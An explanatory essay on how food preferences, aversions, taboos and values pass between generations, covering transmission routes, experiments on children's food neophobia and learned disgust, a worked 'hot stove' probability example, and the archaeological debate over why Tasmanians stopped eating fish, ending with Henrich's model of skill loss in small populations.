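# How preferences and aversions pass between generations, and whether human values drift

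## How people acquire preferences from one another

Cultural transmission is the passing of preferences, beliefs, skills and rules from person to person through teaching, imitation and conversation. Cultural transmission and genes each explain part of what people like and dislike. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* (Bisin and Verdier, 2010) accepts both explanations, then focuses on what people learn. Anthropologists, psychologists and economists study cultural transmission to find out why people with similar bodies eat, marry and worship so differently, and why some people are repelled by things their great-grandparents did every week. Philosophers also worry about whether a society's values can drift in ways its earlier members would never have accepted.

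In a hypothetical village, people eat snails until one year they stop, perhaps because several people fell ill, a priest ruled against snails, or chicken became cheap. The adults still remember the taste, but their children grow up without ever seeing snails served as food. The grandchildren are disgusted when a traveller offers them one.

### Preference, aversion, taboo and value

A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the person can give a reason for it. A villager who takes chicken when offered both chicken and snails prefers chicken, though he may also like snails and eat them happily when the chicken runs out.

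An aversion is a dislike strong enough to make a person avoid something without weighing the pros and cons. Telling the grandchildren that snails are nutritious or free is unlikely to remove their aversion, because they didn't acquire it by weighing facts like these.

A taboo is a rule against a practice that a group shares and enforces by disapproval or punishment, whereas an aversion is one person's dislike. A value is a standard by which people judge what is good or right. It is broader and more stable than a taste for a particular thing. For example, "animals should not suffer needlessly" applies to snails, but also to ploughing, hunting and keeping dogs.

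An aversion, a taboo and a value can each exist without the others. Suppose a village bans eating snails. One old woman gave them up when the village did and scolds anyone who breaks the rule, but she would enjoy a plateful if she were alone in a distant town. She observes a taboo but has no aversion. Her neighbour has an aversion that doesn't depend on the taboo. A bad snail made him ill when he was nineteen, and the smell has sickened him ever since, even in the years before the ban when everyone around him ate snails. The schoolteacher thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. Snails in butter make her hungry, but she didn't eat them even before the ban, when nobody would have minded. Her value went against her preference, and she had no aversion or taboo to reinforce it.

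What people do in private distinguishes many of these cases. Suppose a hungry villager is offered snails and nobody will ever learn whether he ate them. He will eat them if only the taboo was holding him back, and leave them if he has an aversion. The schoolteacher will also leave them, but she can name the principle she would be breaking, and she would refuse lamb for the same reason.

To an observer, though, the old woman and her granddaughter behave identically, since neither eats snails. An archaeologist could find the layer in the village rubbish where the shells stop, but she could not tell from the shells alone whether the villagers had come to consider snails disgusting, forbidden or wrong to eat, or had found something they liked better.

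### Three routes, and three meanings of "generation"

Researchers in cultural evolution, the field that studies cultural change with tools from evolutionary biology, mostly use "culture" to mean anything that people learn from one another, whether a skill, a belief or a dislike. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two of the field's founders, define it as "information capable of affecting individuals' behavior" that people get from others through teaching, imitation and other social learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) presents this definition as fairly typical. In this sense, a person's dislike of snails is a cultural trait if they got it from other people, and "the culture" of a village is shorthand for how such traits are distributed among the villagers.

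A child can acquire a dislike of snails by three routes. In vertical transmission, the child learns from parents. Human genes pass only this way. In oblique transmission, the child learns from other members of the older generation, such as a teacher, an aunt or a priest. In horizontal transmission, people learn from members of their own generation, as when schoolmates jeer at a boy with snails in his lunch. The terms come from epidemiology, according to the textbook chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission*. A child can likewise catch a disease from a parent or a classmate.

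Parents have a particular reason to pass on their own preferences, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. Parents care about how their children's lives go, but they judge those lives by their own preferences, not their children's. In Bisin and Verdier's example, religious parents want their children to prosper but would regret it if prospering meant adopting secular attitudes. They therefore spend time and money on passing on their religion, for instance through school fees or contributions to a church. Similarly, a village mother who loathes snails keeps them from her son because she believes she is sparing him something unpleasant.

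The meaning of "generation" depends on the route of transmission, which makes it hard to say how many generations a change took. In vertical transmission, a generation is one step in a family tree, and its length is the parent's age when the child was born, commonly between twenty and forty years. In oblique transmission, it is an age group. A teacher of twenty-two counts as the older generation to a pupil of ten, although only twelve years separate them, so a habit can pass from teachers to pupils, and from those pupils to their own pupils, within a single family generation. Horizontal transmission doesn't require a generation to pass. The villagers could turn against snails in one summer, so it would make more sense to measure that change in conversations.

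Horizontal transmission produces faster cultural change than vertical transmission, a point that the entry on cultural evolution in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to the population geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. The simulation tutorial *Model 6* cautions that overlapping generations blur the line between oblique and horizontal learning. In real populations, people are born every year and not in batches, so a cousin eight years older could count as either a peer or an elder. Bisin and Verdier combine the oblique and horizontal routes in their basic model, where a child who does not take after the parent copies someone from the population at large. This simplification matters little when the question is whether a trait survives, but it matters more when the question is how quickly a trait can disappear.

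### Four sources of change

Copying by itself tends to preserve existing habits. In *The Inertia of Culture*, Peter Turchin says he uses a fork at dinner because his parents trained him to, because everyone around him does the same, and because the fork is already there. He compares this to Newton's first law, under which a body's motion stays the same until a force acts on it. On this view, habits persist by default, and researchers need to explain the forces that change them or sometimes hold them in place against pressure.

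Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman published the first full mathematical account of such forces in a 1981 book. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, describe how that account separates chance from two kinds of selection, one working through births and deaths and the other through whom and what people copy. Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) distinguished several ways in which copying can favour one variant over another and treated individual learning as a separate force. Together, the two books give four reasons why a learned trait may become more or less common: chance, selection through births and deaths, selective copying, and individual learning.

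Chance in who is copied can change a culture, a process called random cultural drift. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, give the example of a small society where only a few specialists know how to build boats. If they all happen to die young, or have tempers that drive apprentices away, the craft is lost even though nobody chose to abandon it. A village could stop eating snails in the same way if only two cooks knew how to purge them and neither had a pupil. Such accidents matter more in small populations, where only a handful of people may have a particular skill. Richerson and Boyd also include random errors of memory, such as when someone passes on a recipe with a step missing.

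Biased transmission is copying that favours some variants over others. The bias can come from the content, as when people compare snails with chicken directly and choose whichever is less trouble, or remember and repeat a revolting story about snails more readily than a dull one. It can also come from numbers, when people do whatever most of the village does. Richerson and Boyd think this makes sense, because the most common way of doing something is often a good way, and following the majority saves the effort of finding out. The bias can also come from who is being copied. It is hard to tell which of a successful man's habits made him successful, so an admirer may imitate as many of them as possible, including his diet.

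Turchin's history of the fork, taken from the sociologist Norbert Elias, shows this prestige bias operating over several centuries. A Byzantine princess who married a doge of Venice in the eleventh century ate with a small golden fork. Churchmen rebuked her for it, but the fork stayed in Italy. Henry III brought it to the French court in the late sixteenth century, where people mocked his courtiers for their affected manners. Through the seventeenth century only the upper classes used it, and everyone else copied them later. Prestige can also work against a practice. Turchin writes that people in the Mediterranean world and in China strongly resisted trousers because they associated them with low-status barbarians.

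The next source is individual learning from experience, whose effect on culture Boyd and Richerson call guided variation. A person inherits a habit, changes it according to what happens when she tries it, and passes on the changed version. Suppose a girl in the village hears that snails taste of mud, tries one, finds it delicious and teaches her brothers to cook them. Unlike a biased copier, who picks among existing variants, she tested what she was told and replaced it with a preference of her own. Her brothers benefit without taking the risk she took. Richerson and Boyd regard this inheritance of learned changes as perhaps the most important difference between culture and genes, since a child does not genetically inherit what a parent learned.

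Individual learning usually depends partly on other people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose definitions the Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes, counts learning as social whenever other people influence it, and as individual when someone observes or deals with the environment directly. The same learning can be both. For example, a granddaughter may conclude that snails are not food because she has never seen them in kitchens or markets. She learned this by direct observation, but her grandparents influenced what she saw by removing snails from those places.

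Differences in survival or reproduction are the remaining source. A trait becomes more or less common because of what happens to the people who have it, even if no one changes their mind. Richerson and Boyd give the example of drunk driving. If the habit is mainly learned, the higher death rate of drunk drivers leaves fewer of them for others to imitate, just as it removes their genes. In the village, a famine winter might kill more of the families that refuse snails than of the families that still eat them. Snail-eating would then be more common in spring, even though no survivor had changed their opinion of it.

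People without children can still pass on their preferences, because, as Richerson and Boyd point out, they can still have imitators. A celibate priest may do more to end snail-eating than a mother of eight. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman found a national example in the decline of Italian family size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reasoned that it is implausible that women with small families left more descendants than women with large ones, so if daughters had learned only from their mothers, the habit of having few children should have become less common. It spread anyway, and they concluded that women were learning it from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation.

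### Why the source of a change matters

A working definition of value drift is the movement of a person's or a population's values away from earlier ones by a process that the earlier holders would not endorse. Despite the similar name, it differs from random cultural drift, which is change by chance in any cultural trait, such as pottery patterns. Value drift concerns only values, and chance is just one possible cause. Conformity or imitation of the rich could also lead a population to values that its ancestors would have rejected.

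The definition depends on how values change, so two villages can end up with the same values and still be classified differently. Suppose the snail-eaters valued hospitality and judged a household by whether it fed strangers, and a century later their descendants in both villages think a good household keeps strangers out. In one village, travellers repeatedly brought in a deadly fever, and people who saw this happen reasoned their way to the new standard. The old villagers might well accept that change if they heard the story. In the other village, a rich family shut its gates out of snobbery and everyone else copied them. It is much harder to imagine the old villagers accepting this change.

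The grandchildren's disgust at snails is at first only a change in taste. It becomes a change in values if they start to judge people who eat snails as worse people.

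## Why a practice nobody uses comes to seem strange or wrong

The grandchildren's disgust at snails developed in stages. First the village stopped eating snails, and then children who had never tasted one grew up unfamiliar with them. The aversion came only after that. Snails were not forbidden, as they would have been under a taboo.

Most practices don't move through these four stages in turn. For example, when nobody in a village threshes grain with a flail any more, a child who finds one in a barn still thinks it's a splendid toy. The order can also change. If a priest bans snails while everyone still likes them, the disgust comes a generation later, if at all. So it makes sense to ask about each step separately. Most of the experiments concern food, because psychologists can test a child's reaction to an unfamiliar fruit more easily than to an unfamiliar funeral custom.

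### Never having tasted it

Children are usually wary of foods they have never tasted. According to *Cognitive schemas*, a paper on how children come to accept new foods, people expect an unfamiliar food to taste bad and even to be slightly dangerous, so they avoid it. Psychologists call this reluctance food neophobia. It makes sense in a species that can eat almost anything, because some of what it might try is deadly.

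Repeated tasting reduces this reluctance. Leann Birch and Diane Marlin tested this in *I Don't Like It; I Never Tried It* (1982). Horne, Lowe and colleagues describe the design in *An effective procedure for changing food preferences in 5-7-year-old children* (1995). Two- and three-year-olds tasted five unfamiliar cheeses, one twenty times and the others fifteen, ten, five and two times. A separate study used five unfamiliar fruits, one of which the children didn't taste at all. The children then chose between the foods two at a time. The more often they had tasted a food, the more they preferred it.

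Birch, McPhee and colleagues (1987), in *What kind of exposure reduces children's food neophobia?*, compared the effects of looking at unfamiliar fruits and tasting them in children from just under two to nearly six. The study included 43 children and seven fruits, according to *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food*, a review of 48 papers by Mura Paroche, Caton and colleagues (2017). Each child looked closely at some of the fruits and tasted others, five, ten or fifteen times, and one fruit stayed new until the end. Looking at a fruit made the children like its appearance more but not its taste, while tasting it improved their liking of both. A village child who watches travellers eat snails every summer may therefore stop finding snails odd to look at but still not enjoy eating them.

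Later work mostly agrees. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of strategies to increase vegetable consumption* (Nekitsing, Blundell-Birtill and colleagues, 2018) pooled 30 articles covering 4,017 children aged two to five. Programmes with repeated tastings did better than those without, and children increased their intake more when they hadn't known or hadn't liked the vegetable beforehand. The reviewers recommend at least eight to ten tastings. Children may eat more of a vegetable without liking it more, though. *To Taste or Not to Taste*, a 2025 review of work with American preschoolers, describes an eight-month trial in which a centre put extra fruit and vegetables on its menu twice a week. The children became more willing than those at a comparison centre to try turnip, rutabaga and beet, three of the nine foods in the trial, but they didn't like any of the vegetables better.

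All these experiments gave people more experience of a taste, so they show that people come to like what they taste often, but not that they come to dislike what they stop tasting. The closest evidence on disuse is a small 1982 study by Patricia Pliner, which Horne's team summarises. Twenty-four adults tasted unfamiliar fruit juices up to twenty times and came to prefer the ones they had tasted most, but the preference faded within days. Perhaps people need to keep tasting something to go on liking it, but a week with an unfamiliar juice is weak evidence about a dish that someone ate throughout childhood.

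The age at which a person first encounters a food also matters. Cashdan (1994), in *A sensitive period for learning about food*, proposed that children learn which foods are safe in their first two or three years and learn it less readily afterwards. In her data from schools and child centres in Salt Lake City, children were willing to eat the widest variety of foods between the ages of one and two, but their willingness was low by four. Children whose parents started them unusually late on solid food ate a narrower range throughout childhood. Cashdan thought the late start might have shortened the sensitive period. Alternatively, parents may put off solid food with babies who are already hard to feed.

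Harris and Mason (2017) reviewed the later evidence in *Are There Sensitive Periods for Food Acceptance in Infancy?* and accepted that there is a sensitive period for tastes, after which a child can still learn, but with more difficulty. They think some children may lose the chance to accept new foods altogether, but only those born with a disposition to early and extreme disgust.

Suppose a village child is first served snails at six. She might need to taste them ten times before she likes them, and somebody would have to cook and serve them each time. Few adults are that patient. Carruth, Ziegler and colleagues found that four parents in five stop offering a toddler a food after three to five refusals, and those parents had chosen to serve the food.

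### How children learn disgust

A child who is wary of a plate of snails wants to know what is on it, but a disgusted child wants it taken away and won't eat even the potatoes that touched the snails.

Children start with very little disgust. In 1986 the psychologist Paul Rozin, who did much to establish the study of disgust, and several colleagues offered young children things that most adults would refuse to eat. Among the youngest, 62 per cent ate what looked like dog faeces (it was peanut butter and strong cheese) and 31 per cent ate a whole dried grasshopper. *Disgust is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a Scientific American column by the psychologist Jesse Bering, separates untaught responses to pathogens, such as vomiting after eating a contaminated burger, from a symbolic disgust that comes from culture. Rozin's results suggest that much ordinary disgust at food is also learned, even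 when it feels like instinct.

Children seem to learn much of their disgust from adults. In *Children's Response to Adult Disgust Elicitors*, Stevenson, Oaten and colleagues (2010) presented disgusting things to children aged two to sixteen, first alone and then with a parent. Parents of young children showed more disgust and kept further away from the objects than parents of older children did. Children who reacted strongly to animals, or to social and moral offences, also tended to have parents who did. Because parents and children share genes, this correlation doesn't show that the children learned their reactions. Better evidence will be hard to get, since ethics committees would not allow an experiment that taught some children, but not others, to loathe a harmless food.

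Words can also pass on an aversion when the food isn't there. Horne and colleagues give the example of a child who hears a friend say that tomatoes are horrible, when there are none around, and afterwards says that he hates them too and refuses to eat them. This matters for disused practices because a grandmother can still pull a face at the mention of snails in a village where nobody serves them.

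People may not know they have learned such an aversion. Turchin, in *How Social Norms Are Like Chili Peppers*, recalls eating a horsemeat sandwich in Paris as an experiment. He had grown up in Russia, where by his account people never eat horse, and his stomach was upset that evening. He took this as a sign of how deeply he had absorbed the taboo. The anecdote is weak evidence, because something else could have upset his stomach.

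Children's food preferences resemble their parents' only weakly, even though parents supply their genes and most of their early meals, and may also teach them disgust. Rozin named this the family paradox in 1991. Correlations between parents' and children's food preferences mostly lie between 0, where a parent's preferences don't help predict the child's, and 0.3, where 1 would mean they predict the child's exactly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation among children that goes with variation among their parents, so even a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91 per cent unaccounted for.

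More recent twin research makes the home look even less important. Patel, Donovan and Lee (2020), in *Considering Nature and Nurture in the Etiology and Prevention of Picky Eating*, describe a study of twins aged eight to eleven. Genetic differences explained 78 per cent of the variation in food neophobia, experiences particular to each child explained the other 22 per cent, and the home the twins shared explained none. The study measured wariness of new foods rather than liking for particular dishes, so it doesn't directly update Rozin's figures. If the genetic effects add up, and neophobia is the same trait in adults, a parent's and child's neophobia should correlate at about 0.39 (half of 0.78) through genes alone, which is higher than the usual parent-child correlation for food likes.

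Children pick up some of their preferences from other children. Birch sat preschool children at lunch for four days with classmates who preferred a different vegetable. The children shifted towards their classmates' choice, the three-year-olds more than the four-year-olds.

But the paradox arises largely because a correlation between parents and children picks up only differences between families. In a village where every parent loathes snails and every child learns to loathe them, the families don't differ, so there is no correlation to find, however thorough the teaching was. The same problem applies to the twins, who all grew up in one society. Rozin himself thought that culture was the most useful thing to know about a stranger when guessing what he likes to eat. He and his colleagues had also found that parents and children are more alike in how much contamination bothers them than in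 which foods they like. So parents may have little influence on whether a child likes broccoli and still pass on an aversion that everyone around them shares.

### From rare to wrong

Someone can find snails disgusting without caring whether the neighbours eat them. For a taboo to form, people have to conclude that because their group doesn't do something, its members shouldn't do it.

Children readily infer from what a group usually does that its members ought to do it. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) invented two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who differed in harmless habits such as which berries they ate. They showed children aged four to thirteen, and some adults, individuals who followed their group's habit and others who didn't, such as a Hibble who ate the Glerks' kind of berry. The children disapproved of that Hibble, although nobody had mentioned a rule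 and the berries hurt no one. It made no difference whether the two groups were competing or cooperating. A further experiment showed that the children were reasoning from what the group usually did, and weren't just objecting to a person who had changed his own habits.

Disapproval declined with age, which makes it harder to explain adult taboos this way. However, adults' moral judgments also shift with how common a behaviour is. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic in the Stability and Change of Moral Norms* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments that varied how common altruistic and selfish behaviour was in a group. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common than when they were rare. The researchers also simulated a population whose members judged by this rule of thumb, and its norms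 held steady and then changed suddenly.

In all these experiments, people could see somebody doing the unusual thing. In a village where nobody eats snails, people have nothing to judge until a traveller asks for a plate of them. The anthropologist Dorsa Amir describes a real encounter of this kind in an essay for Nautilus. Parents on the Pacific island of Tanna sleep beside their babies. When the psychologist Cristine Legare told them about parents who put a baby in a separate room, they found it strange and worrying, and asked how the mothers could tell whether their babies were safe. This was a reasonable concern. People who object to an unfamiliar practice can often give a reason, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they would have thought of it if the practice had been common.

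Disgust probably makes it easier for an unused practice to come to seem wrong. Fessler and Navarrete (2003), in *Meat Is Good to Taboo*, compared food taboos in 78 cultures and found that people prize meat yet forbid it more than any other kind of food. They attribute this to disgust, which animal products arouse more strongly than plants do, in keeping with the greater risk of catching a disease from meat. On their account, a private aversion becomes a public rule in several ways. People acquire the aversion by watching others fall ill or recoil. Someone who finds a food revolting is also revolted by seeing another person eat it, and wants that person to stop. Once most people avoid the food, they start to treat avoiding it as proper, much as the children did with the Hibbles.

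The survey is good evidence of which foods people forbid, but weaker evidence of how they came to forbid them, because the researchers compared existing taboos and couldn't observe one developing.

### Why avoidance protects itself

If you wrongly think you like a food, you will eat it again and find out, but if you wrongly think you dislike it, you will avoid it and won't learn otherwise. Jerker Denrell, who studies how people and organisations learn, built a theory on this asymmetry. He and James March called it the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Denrell applied it to first impressions. We keep meeting people we like and so correct our mistakes about them, but we avoid people we dislike, so our mistakes about them persist.

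Many people can give up a food they would usually enjoy. Suppose any villager who ate snails regularly would enjoy three plates out of four. Each villager keeps eating them until the bad plates outnumber the good ones, then gives up for life, which is a reasonable enough rule. Of a hundred villagers, 25 will get a bad plate first and quit. About five more will have a good plate followed by two bad ones, and a few will quit later.

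To find the total, let *x* be the chance that a villager's bad plates ever outnumber the good. Either the first plate is bad, with a chance of 1/4, or it is good, with a chance of 3/4, and the bad plates then have to gain two places in succession, with a chance of *x* times *x*. So

*x* = 1/4 + (3/4)*x*²,

which gives *x* = 1/3. (The equation has another solution, *x* = 1, but that would mean everyone quits, which doesn't happen when good plates are the more common.) A third of the village ends up avoiding a dish that every one of them would usually enjoy. If the same hundred people had to eat twenty plates each before making up their minds, we'd expect fewer than one of them to count more bad plates than good.

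Now suppose that children taste snails only if their parents eat them, and that all families are the same size. Two thirds of the first generation go on eating snails. Two thirds of the eaters' children do too, which is 44 per cent of the village, and the figure then falls to 30 per cent and 20 per cent in the next two generations. This happens even though the snails taste as good as ever and nobody has banned them. If half of the avoiders' children taste snails at a neighbour's house, the decline stops when half the village still eats them. Three quarters of all children then taste snails, and two thirds of those children go on eating them, which keeps the share at half.

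Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested the basic idea in 2004 with a computer game. Players found beans of different shapes and markings. Some beans gave them energy and others took energy away, and players could only find out which by eating them. Players learned to recognize the bad beans better than the good ones. When they mistook a good bean for a bad one, they avoided it and so had no chance to discover the mistake.

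Horne and colleagues saw something similar at an actual dinner table in their own experiment with four children aged five to seven, each of whom reliably refused six foods. One child, SR, ate none of the six when the parents simply served them. The researchers then showed SR short films in which older children called the Food Dudes praised a particular food, and they offered SR small gifts for eating it. SR ate kiwi fruit on all three evenings of this treatment, kept eating it after the films and gifts stopped, and was still finishing it six months later. SR seems to have been refusing a food that SR liked. SR also ate celery and black-eye beans for the rewards, but had given up both by the six-month check, so perhaps SR had been right to refuse them.

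SR is only one child, and bribing children to try a food doesn't always work. In earlier experiments by Birch and others, children who had to drink something before they were allowed to play came to like the drink less. Still, SR would never have found out what kiwi fruit was like without some push from outside. A famine, a bet or an insistent host might push a villager who avoids snails to try them.

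### Quill pens and chillies

Disuse alone isn't enough to produce an aversion. People buy quill pens as presents, pay extra to arrive at a wedding in a horse-drawn carriage, and go on holiday in sailing boats that nobody needs for trade any more. None of these things goes into the mouth or looks likely to carry disease, and parents don't grimace at them in front of their children. People also still come across them, whether on a sailing trip or in museums and costume dramas, where they are usually shown favourably, and because of this continued contact they can come to seem quaint.

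Disused practices that involve the body are a harder test, and some of them have come back. Amir writes that three out of four American babies were bottle-fed in the 1970s, so many families may have lost their first-hand knowledge of breastfeeding. A later generation relearned it, often with difficulty. Parents are also slowly returning to sleeping beside their babies, which was widespread in the United States until the nineteenth century. In both cases, other people at home or abroad had never stopped.

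The practice of families handling their own dead has been slower to come back. Victorian families laid out their dead in the parlour, received visitors around the body and sometimes had the embalming done in the kitchen. Western families now mostly leave this work to professionals and, as Amir describes it, take care to keep children away from death. Adults have dropped the practice and also taught their children that it should be kept out of sight.

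Chilli presents the opposite problem, because people keep eating it even though it hurts. Its active ingredient, capsaicin, sets off the nerves that signal pain. If people avoided everything that hurt them once, as they would a hot stove, nobody would get past the first bite. Turchin first ate chilli at about twenty, in a Thai restaurant in the United States, and wept. He never learned to order it very hot, and couldn't understand how Thais enjoyed it. But he writes that where everyone eats chilli, children learn to read the pain as pleasure. A child there can't follow the villagers' rule and quit after a bad plate, because chilli is in tomorrow's dinner too, and everyone else at the table is plainly enjoying it.

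Chilli also shows that a whole population can come to like an unfamiliar food. The plant is native to the Americas, and Europeans brought it to Southeast Asia only in the Age of Discovery, so the first Thais to eat it could not have learned to enjoy it from their parents.

Time and disuse don't produce an aversion by themselves. The thing has to be of a kind that people easily find disgusting, which in practice often means that it comes from an animal or involves the body. Children have to miss it in their early years, pick up disgust at it from adults or friends, and then be able to go through life without trying it. The flail in the barn is unfamiliar and easy to avoid, but no one ever showed disgust at it. Snails meet every condition, provided that somebody in the village keeps saying how horrible they are. Time removes the people who remember enjoying snails and who might have cooked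 a child her first ten plates of them.

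## Did Tasmanians lose the taste for fish?

The best-known case of a people giving up a food and later finding it disgusting comes from Tasmania, an island off the south-east of Australia. Europeans who landed there in the eighteenth century caught enormous numbers of fish, which surprised the Aboriginal people watching. According to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), the Tasmanians repeatedly refused the fish they were offered and were disgusted at the thought of eating it, though they readily accepted other things. They ate other food from the sea, including shellfish, seals, and crustaceans that women dived for in cold water.

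Colonists assumed that the Tasmanians had never learned to fish. William Charles Wentworth wrote in 1819 that they had "no knowledge whatever of the art of fishing". The archaeologist Rhys Jones quoted him in a lecture, *Calories and Bytes* (Jones 1978). By then, Jones had dug up a good deal of evidence that the Tasmanians' ancestors ate fish for thousands of years.

### The bones at Rocky Cape

In the summer of 1963–64 Jones spent about five weeks digging in a cave at Sisters' Creek, on Tasmania's north coast. It held up to five feet of midden, the shells, bones and ash that build up where people eat. He found hundreds of fish bones in the midden. His early reports, collected in *Rocky Cape and the problem of the Tasmanians* (Jones, 1971), point out that this conflicted with the standard reference work, which said the Tasmanians didn't eat fish.

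He then dug in two caves at Rocky Cape, about six miles to the west. The lowest layers of the South Cave are roughly 8,000 years old, so people moved in around the time the rising sea reached the foot of the cliffs. In the oldest phase, six to eight thousand years ago, seals and fish made up more than 95 per cent of the meat, excluding shellfish.

The upper layers had no fish bones. Other archaeologists found the same pattern elsewhere on the island. According to Henrich's summary, fish bones were becoming rarer by 5,000 years ago and had disappeared from sites all over Tasmania by about 3,800 years ago. Jones estimated that fish had supplied about 21 per cent of the meat before the decline, second only to seals and three times as much as wallabies.

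Decay probably doesn't explain the missing bones. *There were plenty of fish in the sea*, a survey of fish-eating in Australia's past by Disspain, Manne and Lambrides, explains that acid soil dissolves fish bone but a shell midden preserves it well, because the shells keep the soil neutral. The older bones also had more time to rot, yet they are the ones that survived.

Disspain and colleagues also describe a 1987 study of two bone samples from Rocky Cape, both about 8,000 years old. Most of the fish were rocky-reef species, such as wrasse, conger eel and leatherjacket. Based on the local waters and how people fish there, the study suggested that the inhabitants had caught these fish in baited box traps. Traps that stranded fish at low tide would have worked better for the other species, including mullet and whiting, which live in bays and estuaries.

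### Did seals eat the fish?

All this assumes that people caught the fish. Henrich reports a 2002 argument by Bassett that the bones could have come from inside seals instead. Hunters who cut up a seal in a cave would have spilled its last meals onto the floor, and Bassett noted that the fish at Rocky Cape were of the sizes and kinds that seals eat. On this view, neither the ancient Tasmanians nor the ones Europeans met ate fish.

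Henrich replies that seal bones appear in the layers up to the time of European contact, but fish bones stop earlier. If the fish had arrived inside seals, fish bones should appear in the later layers too.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because hunters might have started gutting seals on the beach, or killing them at another age or season, when their stomachs held less. A closer study of the fish bones could help, since stomach acid should have marked any that came from seals. Until someone rules out seals as the source, it is likely but not certain that Tasmanians once ate fish.

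If Bassett is right, the Tasmanians were refusing a food that nobody they knew of had ever eaten, not one they had lost the taste for. That is much less surprising, given how wary even small children are of unfamiliar food.

### What people said about it

The reports of disgust come from European visitors, who would have found it hard to tell an aversion from a taboo by watching someone refuse a fish. The Tasmanians accepted other gifts, which suggests only that they didn't refuse fish simply because they distrusted the visitors.

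Historians and archaeologists have written much about the Tasmanians of that period, but have had few of the Tasmanians' own words to work from. In *The polemics of eating fish in Tasmania* (2007), the historian Rebe Taylor went back to one neglected source, the interview notes of Ernest Westlake, an English amateur scientist. Westlake travelled around the island between 1908 and 1910 collecting stone tools, and interviewed 95 Tasmanians, Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal, about how Aboriginal people had traditionally lived.

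These interviews took place more than a century after British colonists arrived. In *The Westlake Papers*, N. J. B. Plomley, who edited the notes, writes that Westlake let people ramble and didn't ask them to clear up what was obscure. Westlake decided early on that he had come too late to learn much. Some of his informants also described mainland Australian customs as Tasmanian, an easy mistake in the islands of Bass Strait, where some families descended from mainland women who had lived with sealers. Still, Plomley thinks Westlake's questions about food and cooking produced some useful information.

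Even clear testimony from 1909 that somebody's grandmother ate fish would therefore be hard to interpret. She might have come from the mainland, or she might have been a Tasmanian who learned to eat fish from the sealers. The second case would mean that a person could lose the aversion within one lifetime, but neither would show that the people who refused fish in the eighteenth century had secretly been eating it.

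Taylor doesn't dismiss Jones's archaeology. In a companion article, *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, she points out that he had corroborated evidence from the middens for his 1971 claim that the Tasmanians had stopped eating fish, but no such evidence for his 1977 claim that they had also lost the ability to make fire.

The dispute became bitter because of what Jones inferred from the bones. *Reliable Mr Robinson and the Controversial Dr Jones* recounts that he supposed thousands of years of isolation had made the Tasmanians slowly regress. Bones in a rubbish heap can't support that judgment of a whole people. Plenty of societies refuse foods that their neighbours enjoy, and nobody thinks the English are less clever than the French because they don't eat snails.

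### A taboo, or better food?

If the bones do come from human meals, a taboo may explain why Tasmanians stopped eating fish. It would account for people refusing fish that someone else had caught, and societies forbid animal foods more often than other foods. But the bones became scarce over more than a thousand years, which doesn't look like the result of a single ruling. The taboo would also have had to spread widely. Jones counted nine groups in Tasmania, which he loosely called tribes, each with its own language and customs, and he thought relations between them were uncooperative and sometimes hostile. A taboo could have spread slowly from one group to the next, but no direct evidence of one survives.

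Several archaeologists have argued instead that the Tasmanians made a sensible choice. Allen, for example, suggested in 1979 that people at Tasmania's latitude did better to concentrate on seals and mutton birds, which are fat seabirds that nest in burrows. Jones estimated that coastal Tasmanians needed only about one kilocalorie a day from each metre of shoreline, or roughly one fish per metre a year. With so few people to feed, they might have given up fish without going hungry. But giving up fish may be part of the reason the population was so small.

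Henrich answers by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan, who lived in a similar environment ten degrees further south, in Tierra del Fuego at the tip of South America. They ate much the same seals, birds, shellfish and land animals, but also a lot of fish, which they caught with baited lines, barbed spears and nets. If a cold coast made fishing a waste of time, they should have given it up too. Henrich also notes that the proportions of the other foods in the Tasmanian middens hardly changed after the fish disappeared. If people had switched from fish to seals, seals should have made up a larger share of those foods.

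The choice would in any case explain only why people stopped fishing. Someone who thinks fishing is too much trouble should still gladly accept a fish from a stranger.

### How a small population can lose a skill

Henrich's own explanation starts with the Tasmanians' small toolkit, which had about 24 items. Across the strait, Aboriginal Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. Some of the difference came from tools the Tasmanians had lost. Rocky Cape had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago it had one for every fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago it had none. The sea had cut the island off from the mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and Henrich thinks this left too few people learning from one another to keep up the more difficult crafts.

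In his model, everyone who learns a craft tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount α, but the results vary, and β measures their spread. Occasionally a learner makes a lucky mistake or tries something new and becomes more skilled than the person he copied. The next generation then copies him.

The number of learners matters because a larger group is more likely to include a very lucky one. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail at the skilled end. For this curve, the best of *N* learners is on average β ln *N* ahead of the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation aims at that person's level and typically falls short by α. Because of the long tail, however, the average copy is a little better than the typical one, by 0.577β.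 Putting these together, the average skill changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term lowers skill and the second raises it. They balance when *N*, the number of learners, equals e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577). With more learners than that, skill improves from one generation to the next, and with fewer it declines. If some people copy their parents instead, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same.

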